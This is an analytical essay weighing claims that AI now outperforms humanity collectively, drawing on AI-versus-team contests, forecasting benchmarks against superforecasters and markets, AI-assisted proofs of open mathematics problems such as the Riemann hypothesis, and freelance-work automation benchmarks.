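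How much the task weights matter depends on the claim. If an AI did better than organised humanity on every task, it would be ahead under any positive weighting. As long as AI leads on some tasks and trails on others, whether it is ahead overall depends on the weights. Wang's "1000x" would be in doubt even if AI led on every task, because the size of its lead could differ from task to task.

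## Contests between AI systems and groups of people

Most tests compare AI with people working alone, but in these contests an AI and a group attempt the same task under the same rules. They therefore come closest to testing for Ngo's (t,n)-AGI, an AI that beats any *n* people working together for time *t*, and each contest can be plotted by its *n* and *t*.

### Five Go champions and three programmers

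In May 2017 Google DeepMind's AlphaGo played a team of five Go world champions in Wuzhen, China. The five could talk during the game, according to the International Go Federation's *Go summit in Wuzhen to keep going*. The American Go Association reports that they also had their own board for trying out variations. AlphaGo won after 254 moves.

AlphaGo's earlier victories over individual champions make luck an unlikely explanation for this single win. But the game doesn't show whether five champions play better together than one does alone. The International Go Federation thought the format put extra pressure on the human team. If discussion hurt the team's play as much as it helped, the result was in effect another win over a single champion.

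In the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), university teams of three have five hours to write programs that solve a set of problems. The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* reports that OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems at the 2025 World Finals. The best human team, from St Petersburg State University, solved 11, according to *Google and OpenAI Models Outperform Humans at ICPC Coding Finals*. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that its Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved 10 in a combined 677 minutes, which would have placed it second.

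OpenAI's system solved only one more problem than the winning team, but no university team solved that problem. The system therefore solved more problems than well over a hundred teams combined, counting a problem as solved if any team solved it. The teams worked separately, so this doesn't show that the AI would have beaten several hundred students working together.

TechSpot notes that neither company officially entered. OpenAI says that its system received the problems in the same format as the students and had the same time limit, and that an official judge marked its programs. GPT-5 solved 11 problems, and an experimental model solved the last and hardest one. Willison (2025) adds that OpenAI's models could run their code but had no internet access.

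The students and the AI systems had equal time but not equal resources. A student team of three shares one computer, while a company can run as many instances of its model as it has chips for. Twelve separate problems suit a system that can attempt all of them at once. A single problem that required five hours of consecutive reasoning would have been a fairer test.

### Forecasts against groups of experts

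Forecasting contests ask about events that haven't happened yet. Unlike in a programming contest, where the setters already know the solutions, nobody has the answers, and no model can have read them in training. *AI forecasting in 2026* rejects earlier claims that AI had caught up with the best forecasters because those claims relied on past questions, where information about the outcome can leak into a model's research.

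The usual measure of accuracy is the *Brier score*, the average of $(p - o)^2$ over all questions, where $p$ is the forecast probability and $o$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, while a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25.

The Forecasting Research Institute uses a benchmark called ForecastBench to compare AI with *superforecasters*, the people with the best forecasting records. Half the questions in each round come from prediction platforms (market questions) and half from data series such as share prices (dataset questions). *Foresight Arena* (2026) reports that in the first results, from 2024, superforecasters scored 0.096, the general public 0.121 and the best language models 0.122, where lower is better. The models needed to see a crowd's forecasts on the market questions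 to reach that score.

By July 2026, several AI systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The best system, from Cassi AI, splits a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines the forecasts of several models. The institute tested whether this system and the superforecasters were equally accurate and got a p-value of 0.41, which means that a gap this large would often arise by chance if they were. The test therefore found no significant difference in accuracy, but it does not show that the two are equally accurate.

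The comparison uses little human data. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that AI systems keep improving while the human forecasts date from a single round in 2024. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the benchmark's data, reports that 39 superforecasters took part and that 57 of their market questions have resolved, while AI entries answered up to 3,076 market questions from other rounds. The two sides never answered the same market question, so the benchmark compares how far each beat the market price on its own set. On average, only eight of the 39 superforecasters answered each question, according to *AIA Forecaster* (2025), and the benchmark used the median of their forecasts.

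The forecasting platform Metaculus runs a stricter contest, in which ten professional forecasters ("Pros") and the ten best AI bots answer the same questions at the same time. The bots can't see the Pros' forecasts. Metaculus combines each team's answers, mostly by taking the median, and computes a head-to-head score. On a yes-or-no question, this score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities the two teams gave to the actual outcome. The last column of the table converts each average score back into a ratio.

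| Season | Bot team's score against the Pros | Significant? | Bots' probability for the actual outcome, relative to the Pros' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | Yes | 11% lower |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | No | 9% lower |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | Yes | 16% lower |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | Yes | 18% lower |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No | 1.2% lower |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No | 0.3% lower |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the summer result. Metaculus warns against reading the spring result as a tie, because the 95% interval for that result ran from −4.87 to 2.37. If results keep varying as much from question to question, establishing a lead of 1.25 points would take about 830 questions, compared with the 99 in spring. The evidence for improvement since 2025 is much clearer than the evidence for who is ahead.

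On 5 September 2026, an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to anyone, for the first time. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that AIs also came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. Jeffrey Liang, who developed the winning bot, had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. A bot from the AI company Preseen had come third in the spring 2026 Cup, according to Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026).

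Winning the Cup means doing better than each entrant separately, so on the grid it counts as *n* = 1 however many people enter. The result of a single tournament can also depend heavily on luck. Entrants earn points for how close their forecasts are and how long they stay close, so the format rewards constant updating, and a bot can check the news every hour without getting tired. In Telling the Future, a forecaster who works with Preseen calls such placings "more like exhibition results".

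The questions in all these contests cover the next few months, and mostly concern whether or when a single event will happen. A government usually wants to know what would happen if it adopted a policy. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that about a year ago AI systems did significantly worse on such conditional questions, and that experts think they still trail top superforecasters on them. AI forecasters are also too new for anyone to have tested them rigorously on questions about the distant future.

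### Against the market price

A prediction market lets people bet on an event, and the price can be read as a probability. The price reflects the views of everyone who trades, a much larger group than ten Pros. Comparing an AI's forecasts with market prices is the closest practical test of whether the AI is efficient relative to humanity, meaning that nobody can predict its errors.

Most AI forecasters on ForecastBench are less accurate than prediction markets. Of 527 entries with enough resolved market questions, Dominus found that 442 were significantly less accurate, and none was significantly more accurate after a correction for the number of tests. The comparison slightly disadvantages the forecasters, because it uses the market price on the day forecasts were due, while they had seen a price from ten days earlier. On the published leaderboard, 88% of entries do no better than the newer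 price and 75% do no better than the older one.

Most of the AI systems would have scored higher by copying the price. The benchmark's own models, which have no search tools, scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, on an index where always answering 50% earns 50 points. Submitting the older price unchanged would have scored 70.9.

The two exceptions are Cassi's system, whose Brier score was 0.022 better than the market's, and the superforecasters, whose score was 0.017 better. Each lead is statistically significant when tested alone. Dominus considers it fair to test them alone because others had singled out both before the analysis.

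Even a lead over the market is not enough for efficiency. Suppose the AI's Brier score is $B_{\text{AI}}$, the market's is $B_{\text{m}}$, and $D$ is the average squared difference between their forecasts. Someone who moves each AI forecast a fraction $w$ of the way towards the price gets a score of

$$(1-w)B_{\text{AI}} + wB_{\text{m}} - w(1-w)D$$

For a small $w$, this improves on the AI's own score unless

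$$B_{\text{m}} - B_{\text{AI}} \geq D$$

The AI's lead over the market must therefore be at least as large as the average squared difference between its forecasts and the market price. An AI that ties with the market but makes different forecasts fails, because people can improve its forecasts by moving them slightly towards the price. Cassi's lead of 0.022 is enough only if its forecasts typically differ from the price by less than about 15 percentage points (the square root of 0.022). At the low end of the 95% interval for its lead, 0.0055, the limit is about 7 points.

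Passing the test would show efficiency only relative to the people who trade in these markets. Some questions attract few traders, and half the prices in the data are within five percentage points of 0 or 100%, which leaves little to predict.

Sports betting prices have far more money behind them. In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, Ding, Guo and Xu (2026) had four frontier models forecast all 104 matches of the tournament. None had a better Brier score than the market. Their returns on virtual bets ranged from −18% to +10%, and all four lost money when they bet against the market.

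Some AI traders do make money. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, gained 6% between June and early September on a portfolio of \$100,000 at the prediction market Kalshi, Hindustan Times reports. One of Preseen's developers turned \$35 into \$1.94 million in seven months. These profits are compatible with the poor average results, because a trader can choose to bet only when the AI's forecast differs from the market price, while a benchmark scores every question.

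Individual fortunes are weak evidence, because someone who made only fair bets and kept risking the winnings would have about a 1 in 55,000 chance of multiplying \$35 that far. Among several hundred thousand such gamblers, we would expect a few to succeed. Steady profits across many traders would show that an AI can find errors in prices, but they would not establish efficiency, which requires that people can't find errors in the AI's forecasts. Prices also become a worse benchmark for human forecasting as more AIs trade.

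### Adding more agents

Metaculus varied the size of the bot team in spring 2026 and found that adding bots improved accuracy only up to a point. If the bots had behaved like independent people, larger teams would have kept getting more accurate. The best bot alone scored −4.51 against the Pros, teams of two to ten scored around −2, and larger teams did worse, until results levelled off at about fifty bots. Wilson reports that in summer the team of ten scored −0.26 and a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08.

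Two things could cause this. Similar models may make correlated errors. In the World Cup experiment, all four models picked the same most likely result in 92% of matches. Metaculus also added bots in order of rank, so larger teams had weaker bots on average, and the median of 274 forecasts depends on the mediocre majority. The data can't separate the two effects, but adding equally good bots would show how much correlated errors matter.

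*Foresight Arena* describes a 2024 experiment in which the combined forecasts of twelve language models were statistically indistinguishable in accuracy from those of a crowd of 925 people over a three-month tournament. The people were ordinary participants, not superforecasters, and were not asked to work together.

These limits also affect how to match human and AI budgets. A superforecaster team can charge more than \$10,000 and take a week, according to Hindustan Times, while FutureSearch needs ten minutes and a few dollars. For the price of one human forecast, a customer could buy a few thousand from an AI. If accuracy stops improving after about ten forecasts, nearly all of that spending adds no accuracy, and the AI's advantage is in cost and speed.

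### Research teams

Agents can divide the work in more ways when they do research than when their answers are averaged. From August to November 2026, nearly 1,000 AI agents from 35 laboratories did research on alphaXiv, a platform for papers that have not been peer reviewed. The Russian technology site iXBT describes the experiment in *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* (2026). In 12 weeks the agents produced 936 studies and exchanged almost 9,500 messages. They criticised one another's plans, withdrew mistaken claims and founded a journal whose reviewers reran the experiments.

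Two AI judges then scored 202 of the papers against comparable recent papers by people, without knowing which were which:

| Criterion | Agents, out of 10 | People, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental rigour | 9.02 | 7.00 |
| Conclusions supported by the evidence | 9.32 | 7.23 |
| Novelty | 7.05 | 7.45 |
| Importance | 7.04 | 7.34 |

The agents led by large margins on the criteria that a careful checker can improve by repeating the work. They often chose familiar topics and small variations on existing tests. People set the general directions and budgets, and had to sort through the output for results worth attention. Using AI judges is a serious weakness, because they may favour the way other AI systems write. The experiment also ran at only one size, so it can't show whether 1,000 agents achieve more per agent than ten would.

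Human experts were more critical. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both of the agents' papers. Two papers are a tiny sample, and judges who have already answered a question may prefer their own approach. However, these judges knew what a good answer required, which can't be assumed of an AI judge.

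In August 2026 Anthropic reported results from its automated alignment researchers alongside results from 28 human researchers. The automated researchers are AI agents that study how to make AI systems behave as people intend. Anthropic said this was not a direct comparison, so it doesn't count as a win for either side.

### From five people to 8 billion

The table places the contests on the grid. The forecasting times are upper limits. In spring, for example, the Pros had 99 questions in 98 days, so they could spend at most about a day on each.

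| Contest | People (*n*) | How they combined | Time (*t*) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, 2017 | 5 | Discussed their moves | Hours | AI won the only game |
| ICPC, 2025 | 3 | Worked as a team | 5 hours for 12 problems | AI won, 12 to 11 |
| Twelve models, 2024 | 925 | Averaged | Part of three months | No clear difference |
| ForecastBench, 2026 | About 8 per question | Median | Less than a day per question | No clear difference |
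| Metaculus bots and Pros, 2026 | 10 | Mostly the median | About a day per question | No clear difference |
| Metaculus Cup, 2026 | 1, in a field of hundreds | Not at all | Part of four months | AI came first |

The research comparisons are missing because the human papers had no common time limit or team size. They are also the only cases here where the work could take months, and the only ones where somebody had to judge quality instead of checking an answer. AI does best in contests where a game, a program or an event settles the result.

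The largest group of people that worked together against an AI in these contests had five members, and humanity is 1.6 billion times as large. Kasparov's World Team had more than 50,000 members, but its opponent was a person. Humanity is about 9 million times as large as the crowd of 925, but that crowd's answers were simply averaged. The longest fixed working time was five hours, at the ICPC, and a working year of 2,000 hours is 400 times as long.

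An ICPC team supplies 15 person-hours of work. Ngo's standard of 8 billion people working for a year is about a trillion times as much. Even if all 925 forecasters had spent a full working day on one question, they would have supplied 7,400 person-hours, and Ngo's standard would still be about 2 billion times as much.

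## AI results on problems no human had solved

In the contests, AI competed against at most 925 people at a time. Open problems in mathematics have no such limit, because anyone in the world can work on them for as long as they like, using everything others have published. If an AI finds the first solution, it has done something no person or group had managed. Open problems also have no answer key that limits how high an AI can score.

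Humanity has never worked on an open problem as a single team, and open problems have received very different amounts of attention. Leading mathematicians have worked on some for a century, while others have only appeared on a list that hardly anyone read.

### Solutions announced before November 2026

Epoch AI's FrontierMath Erdős set contains 68 of the hundreds of problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of them in a fixed-budget run. The reported total across all attempts was five.

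One of the better-known results came in May 2026, when an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, an 80-year-old claim about how many pairs among *n* points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* describes this as the first time a language model had settled a somewhat famous problem.

In September, OpenAI announced a result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids such as water:

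$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial t} + (u\cdot\nabla)u = -\nabla p + \nu\,\Delta u + f, \qquad \nabla\cdot u = 0$$

Here $u$ is the fluid's velocity, $p$ its pressure, $\nu$ its viscosity and $f$ an outside force, such as stirring. The open question was whether a flow that starts out smooth always stays smooth or can break down in finite time. OpenAI claimed to have proved that breakdown can occur in the *forced* problem, in which the mathematician may choose a smooth force $f$ that causes it.

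The question is one of seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a \$1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. Under the institute's official description, any of four results would qualify, and two of them are breakdown under a suitable smooth force. OpenAI's version can therefore qualify, but it leaves open whether breakdown can occur without an external force.

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University posted related papers on the same day as OpenAI. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* describes the quarrel over credit that followed. In November the pair announced what Understanding AI calls a stronger solution. The Clay Institute cannot yet have recognised any of these results, because its rules require publication, general acceptance and a wait of at least two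 years.

On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Many came with proofs that a computer can check, and OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors. Understanding AI counts 706 significant results in the manuscripts. Genewein and colleagues also mention "candidate" refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard assumption in computer science about how long certain searches must take. Until someone confirms a refutation, it should be counted separately from the checked proofs.

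### A machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November, Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. Bernhard Riemann stated it in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which is defined by

$$\zeta(s) = 1 + \frac{1}{2^s} + \frac{1}{3^s} + \dots$$

when the real part of $s$ is above 1, and which mathematicians extend to other complex numbers. According to the hypothesis, the function's zeros all have real part ½, apart from some well-understood ones called trivial zeros.

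The zeros determine how far the prime numbers can stray from their expected frequency. Let $\pi(x)$ be the number of primes up to $x$, and $\mathrm{li}(x)$ the standard estimate of that number. If the hypothesis is true, then for every $x$ of at least 2,657,

$$|\pi(x) - \mathrm{li}(x)| < \frac{\sqrt{x}\,\ln x}{8\pi}$$

There are 78,498 primes up to one million. The estimate is about 130 too high, which is within the error of 550 that the formula allows. Computers had confirmed such cases long ago, but a proof has to cover every $x$.

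AI had proved a weaker statement, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a month earlier. It requires only that no zero has a real part above some fixed number less than 1. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts had worked through that proof, unlike other recent AI proofs.

Nobody has yet done this for Alpöge's. He published a four-page note and about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a mathematical argument. He said a machine-generated written version ran to more than 250,000 pages.

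The first reports called the proof unverified, and Common Dreams still did so when it covered Wang's post of 22 November. By then this was out of date. On 21 November, the Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified that the proof was correct. (Mathlib is the main library of mathematics written in Lean.) Their statement rests on four checks:

- Experts had already vetted Mathlib's own wording of the hypothesis.
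- Dozens of people compiled the code without errors.
- Two independent tools compared the theorem that Alpöge proved with Mathlib's wording and found them identical.
- Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted every step.

The third check matters because Lean can confirm that an argument proves the statement at the top of the file, but not that this statement correctly expresses the Riemann hypothesis. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, also looked for hidden assumptions and found only Lean's three standard axioms. The verified code also proves the generalised hypothesis for the Dirichlet L-functions, a large family of related functions, but not for every function to which mathematicians have extended the conjecture.

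One program can provide an independent check on another's work. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out that Lean's checker follows fixed logical rules, whereas a language model is statistical, and that separately written checkers are unlikely to share a bug. Two of the checkers also come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false argument, provided standard set theory is sound.

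According to *Гипотеза Римана* (2026), some additional checks were still running on 22 November, but none of the finished ones had found an error. The logic of the proof is thus about as secure as present methods can make it, though mathematicians have only begun to study its ideas. In early December the Clay Institute had not decided whether a proof found with AI could win the prize. According to The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*, the institute's president told the BBC that the rules dated from "a pre-AI era".

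Claude and a professional number theorist, Alpöge, solved the problem together. Alpöge started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting. Stepanov used a technique from calculus that has no direct counterpart for whole numbers. Alpöge says he found a substitute, a chain of transformations called theta lifts. International Business Times' *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* adds that Claude suggested setting the chain's length to the square root of a quantity *X* in the argument.

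Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", and admits he hasn't mastered all the mathematics it used. Steven Strogatz, a mathematician at Cornell, compared the pair to "a very skillful jockey riding a really fast horse", in a report that Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* reproduces. Dividing the credit between them would require a run in which Claude works alone or one in which Alpöge works with a weaker model.

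### Failures, effort and cost

A fair comparison with humanity must include the AI's failures as well as its successes. It must also account for how much work people had put into the problem, which human results the AI used, who chose the problem and what the run cost. The Erdős set is well suited to such a comparison because its list of problems is fixed.

Astra solved two of the 68 problems (2.9%) in the fixed-budget run. Extra attempts raised the total to five, leaving 63 unsolved. Reporting only the higher figure would overstate the model's success on the original budget by a factor of 2.5.

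Calculating a success rate from OpenAI's 722 manuscripts requires knowing how many problems the model tried. If a system has a 2.9% chance of solving each of 100 problems, and the attempts are independent, it has a 95% chance of solving at least one, so a company that announced only its successes would very likely have one to report.

The Riemann hypothesis is less open to the suspicion that an easy target was picked afterwards. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Yudkowsky's observation that earlier successes could have been famous problems that happened to suit AI, whereas people had named this one in advance as a warning sign, more often than any other problem. This doesn't show how often Claude fails on other problems of similar standing.

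The correction for human effort can change the meaning of a result completely. One crude way to estimate it uses a rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. Suppose that each person-year of work has the same unknown chance of solving a problem, and that before anyone tried, every value from 0 to 100% was equally likely. After $E$ person-years without success, the chance that another $m$ will solve the problem is

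$$\frac{m}{E + m + 1}$$

Setting this equal to 2/68 or 5/68 gives the further human work per problem that should match Astra's score, and multiplying by 68 gives the total. The earlier effort in the first column is invented, because nobody has recorded how long people spent on these problems.

| Earlier human effort per problem (person-years) | Total person-years expected to solve 2 of 68 | Total person-years expected to solve 5 of 68 |
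|---|---|---|
| 10 | 23 | 59 |
| 100 | 208 | 545 |
| 1,000 | 2,060 | 5,400 |

Astra's two solutions were worth about one year's work by a small department if mathematicians had barely looked at the problems, and nearly a hundred times as much if they had already spent 1,000 person-years on each problem without solving it. The rule also starts from an optimistic assumption about human researchers, that a 90% chance of success per year is no less likely than a 1% chance. A more pessimistic assumption would raise all the figures.

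The largest figure in the table works out to about 79 person-years per problem, whereas the experts in Google DeepMind's definition of superintelligence have up to 300,000 person-years for one problem.

The age of the Riemann hypothesis is also a poor measure of how much effort has gone into it. International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* notes that many experts spent little time working on it directly because they saw no promising approach. But mathematicians have written hundreds of papers and books on what would follow from it, and some of their methods may have helped. Few Erdős problems are likely to have received as much attention.

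Cost has to include the failed attempts too. If the fixed budget had been \$1,000 per problem (another invented figure), the run would have cost \$68,000, or \$34,000 for each solution. This correction may favour the AI. In the top row of the table, people need more than 11 person-years for each of the two solutions, which would cost far more than \$34,000 in salaries. For the Riemann proof, Engadget's *Anthropic employee claims to have proven the most famous math problem* cites the BBC's figure of six weeks' work, which doesn't show how many instances of Claude ran or how much computing they used.

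People also chose the problems. Riemann and Erdős posed them, Epoch AI picked the 68 problems, and Alpöge decided which approach to the Riemann hypothesis was worth pursuing. Deciding what to work on is a large part of research, and a test that supplies the problems can't measure how well an AI does it.

### Published knowledge and private findings

Every solver builds on earlier work. Alpöge and Claude had Stepanov's proof and the definitions in Mathlib, but these were available to any mathematician. Using published results weakens a claim that AI could have managed without civilisation, but not a claim that AI has added to what civilisation knows.

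Unpublished findings differ from published ones because the rest of humanity can't use them. In September 2026, Reuters reported on a biology case in *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*. The New York Times then published *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, in which a research group in Copenhagen says it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude.

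If the group's account is right, Claude started with the results of four years' work that other biologists had not seen, so its success does not show that it outperformed everyone who had missed the enzyme system. Measuring its contribution would require comparing how far the group got with Claude to how far the same group would have got without it. Claude may well have assisted the group by saving it months or noticing something its members had overlooked. That claim would be much harder to settle than the Riemann claim, because no program can check who had which idea.

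### Wang's argument from the hardest problem

Wang's phrase "1,000 times smarter" comes from his reaction to the Riemann proof. According to Business Today, he argues that nothing humanity has done compares with the proof in intellectual power, and that the discovery of the atomic bomb was "a homework problem" beside it. He concludes that the hardest intellectual problems in nearly every other field must be easier than the proof, as must AI research, so AI could automate that research. In his view, the remaining gaps, such as specialist know-how, no longer concern intelligence.

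Wang supports this with recent history. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 began to do extremely well on the AIME, a mathematics competition for teenagers. He considers its hardest questions more intellectually demanding than everyday engineering or business. Over the next two years, developers added what was missing, such as specialist knowledge and the ability to act as an agent, and AI became very good at programming. He expects the same to happen with research.

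The argument holds only if all intellectual problems can be ranked on a single scale of difficulty, so that a system able to solve the hardest can also solve the rest. The AIME example is partial evidence against this. If competition problems were already harder than everyday programming in 2024, o3 should have been able to do a programmer's job immediately. That took two more years, during which the abilities models lacked mattered more than the one Wang calls intelligence. Even in late 2026, the best models did not meet Epoch AI's standard for an employee.

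Astra's five solutions out of 68 also fit badly with a ladder, since hardly any Erdős problem is as famous as the Riemann hypothesis. This evidence is weaker than it looks because Alpöge used an unreleased version of Claude, not Astra, and guided it for weeks, and because a more famous problem isn't necessarily harder. Testing that version of Claude on the same 68 problems would be useful.

Expert forecasts are another reason for doubt. Understanding AI reports that the leading mathematician Terence Tao had recently suggested 2050 as the date for an AI-assisted proof. Superforecasters gave a 10% chance that AI or people would solve another Millennium problem by the end of 2026. If specialists misjudge what will be hard for AI in their own subject, a problem's difficulty for people is a poor guide to what AI can do in other subjects. This applies both to Wang and to sceptics who expect AI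 to stop at mathematics.

Wang's example of the atomic bomb illustrates a separate weakness. Most of the Manhattan Project's money went into factories for producing uranium and plutonium. Even if the physics was like a homework problem, a brilliant solver would still have had to build the factories.

Proofs can also be checked quickly, which is an unusual advantage. Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* reports that one checker accepted Alpöge's proof in about 28 minutes and another in just over 3. The work on the proof had lasted from 6 October to 16 November, at least 2,000 times as long as either check. An AI can try an idea, have the computer reject it and try again without waiting for a person. By contrast, a company testing whether a drug prolongs life has to wait years for one answer, and a government may never find out what a different policy would have done.

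Yudkowsky accepts this limit but is not much reassured by it. He expects the methods behind the proof to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including the improvement of AI. Developers can measure whether a new training method lowers a model's loss, although this may take far more computing than checking a proof. His version of the argument is more defensible than Wang's because it depends on whether people can test the work, not on where the work stands on a ladder. Testable work could still include a great deal of software and engineering. Understanding AI considers the opposite possibility, that AI will solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

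### Truth without understanding

Some scholars deny that the Riemann proof is a mathematical achievement. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede argue that a proof has to be something people can share and understand, and should give them insight. The mathematician Eugenia Cheng compared the result to flying a helicopter to the top of Everest, which would be a great feat of engineering but have nothing to do with mountaineering.

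The disagreement is partly about whether the task was to establish if the hypothesis is true or to explain why. Alpöge and Claude have established that it is true, but most of the work of explaining why remains, and people may do much of it. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, suggests that producing proofs may no longer be what limits progress in mathematics.

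He also argues that the proof is valuable even if nobody understands it, because it confirms hundreds of earlier results that assume the hypothesis. "Empty" is therefore too strong a word. But Brian Conrad, a mathematician at Stanford, called it "completely outrageous" to release a proof that its author did not fully understand.

Conrad had another proof to compare it with. Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome and a former doctoral student of Conrad's, had worked on the hypothesis for almost 12 years without AI. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Masullo released an unfinished draft of about 940 pages that takes a completely different approach. Conrad considers the draft credible and without major gaps, but Masullo says it is not ready to be submitted, and mathematicians are still reading it.

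If his proof is correct, humanity was close to solving the problem unaided, and AI brought the answer forward by perhaps a year or two. If it is wrong, the answer might have taken decades without AI. Either way, by 20 November 2026 Claude and Alpöge had done more on this question than everyone else in 167 years. To be "smarter than all of humanity collectively", in Musk's words, AI would have to do the same on many other questions, including ones whose answers no program can check.

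## AI's share of work in companies and research

If AI already supplied as much useful thought as humanity, the world's supply would have doubled. Famous proofs would be a small part of the effect, which would also show up in ordinary statistics. The same number of people would produce far more research and software. Legal and engineering work would become cheaper, and economies would grow faster.

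As a rough calculation, suppose that every 1% increase in intellectual work raises the world's output of goods and services by about 0.3% (an invented but moderate figure). Doubling intellectual work would then multiply output by $2^{0.3}$, an increase of about 23%. Spread over three years, that would add about 7 percentage points a year to the world economy's normal growth of about 3%.

Nobody has observed anything like this. In *Six Takeaways from the November Jobs Report*, the economist Dean Baker (2026) found only limited evidence that AI had affected the US labour market. Either AI still contributes much less useful thought than people do, or something prevents its contribution from becoming output. Tests on real work are one way to tell which explanation is right.

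### Freelance projects and office tasks

The Remote Labor Index (RLI) gives AI agents whole jobs that freelancers have already done for money. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (2025) for the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI. According to Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, 358 freelancers on Upwork supplied 550 projects, of which 240 were complete and good enough to use. They include 3D models, animations, floor plans and data reports. The average project took its freelancer 28.9 hours, though half took 11.5 hours or less, and the median price was \$200.

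Three human evaluators compare the AI's work on each project with the freelancer's. They vote on whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as meeting the brief at least as well. The *automation rate* is the share of projects that pass.

The best AI agent passed on 2.5% of remote-work projects in October 2025 and 15.8% in July 2026. Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3% on 10 November, nearly twice the 21.3% of the next model, Claude Opus 5.5. The top score therefore doubled about four times in a little over a year. The Center for AI Safety wrote on X that the score doubles every three months and that AI may soon do all remote work faster and more cheaply than people. But the score can double only once more before it nears 100%, and the projects don't cover all remote work. They come from 23 of Upwork's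 64 categories and exclude physical work, conversations with clients and work whose results take months to judge.

The agents' working conditions have also improved. In the first round they had \$30 and one hour per project. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that in July they had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications, and a second agent that criticised drafts until it approved one or the money ran out. Better conditions alone don't seem to explain much of the rise, because Claude Opus 4.5 scored only about 4% after an earlier round of improvements to them.

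Even when AI can complete a project, it may cost more than a freelancer. In July, Fable 5 could spend up to \$150 on each project. At its 15.8% pass rate, each acceptable result would cost at most \$949 on average, compared with an average freelance price of \$633. The client would also have to identify the acceptable results. With the same spending limit, Fable 5.2's pass rate would reduce the maximum to \$363.

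AI also has trouble checking the results. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it until it agreed with the human evaluators about older models. The judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while the human evaluators passed 6.25%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom, but its 3D model was crude and misshapen. A judge has to open the 3D file in the right program to notice this, and AI agents do that kind of work badly.

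Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, took a different approach at OpenAI. They chose 44 occupations from the nine sectors that contribute most to the US economy, and professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote tasks based on their work. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, compared the two tests in February 2026:

| | Remote Labor Index | GDPval |
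|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 240 real freelance projects | 1,320 tasks devised by professionals |
| Typical output | Design, video, audio, 3D models | Documents and spreadsheets |
| Average human time | 29 hours | 7 hours |
| Graders | Human experts, who compare AI and human work | Human experts, who compare AI and human work |
| Best score, February 2026 | 4% | 74% |

Graders preferred the AI's work on 60% of tasks and called a tie on another 14%, which gives the 74%. RLI also counts ties as successes, so the marking rule doesn't explain the 70-percentage-point gap. The kind of output explains more of it. Models were much better at text than at images and sound, and some standard design programs, including Photoshop, would not run on the agents' computers.

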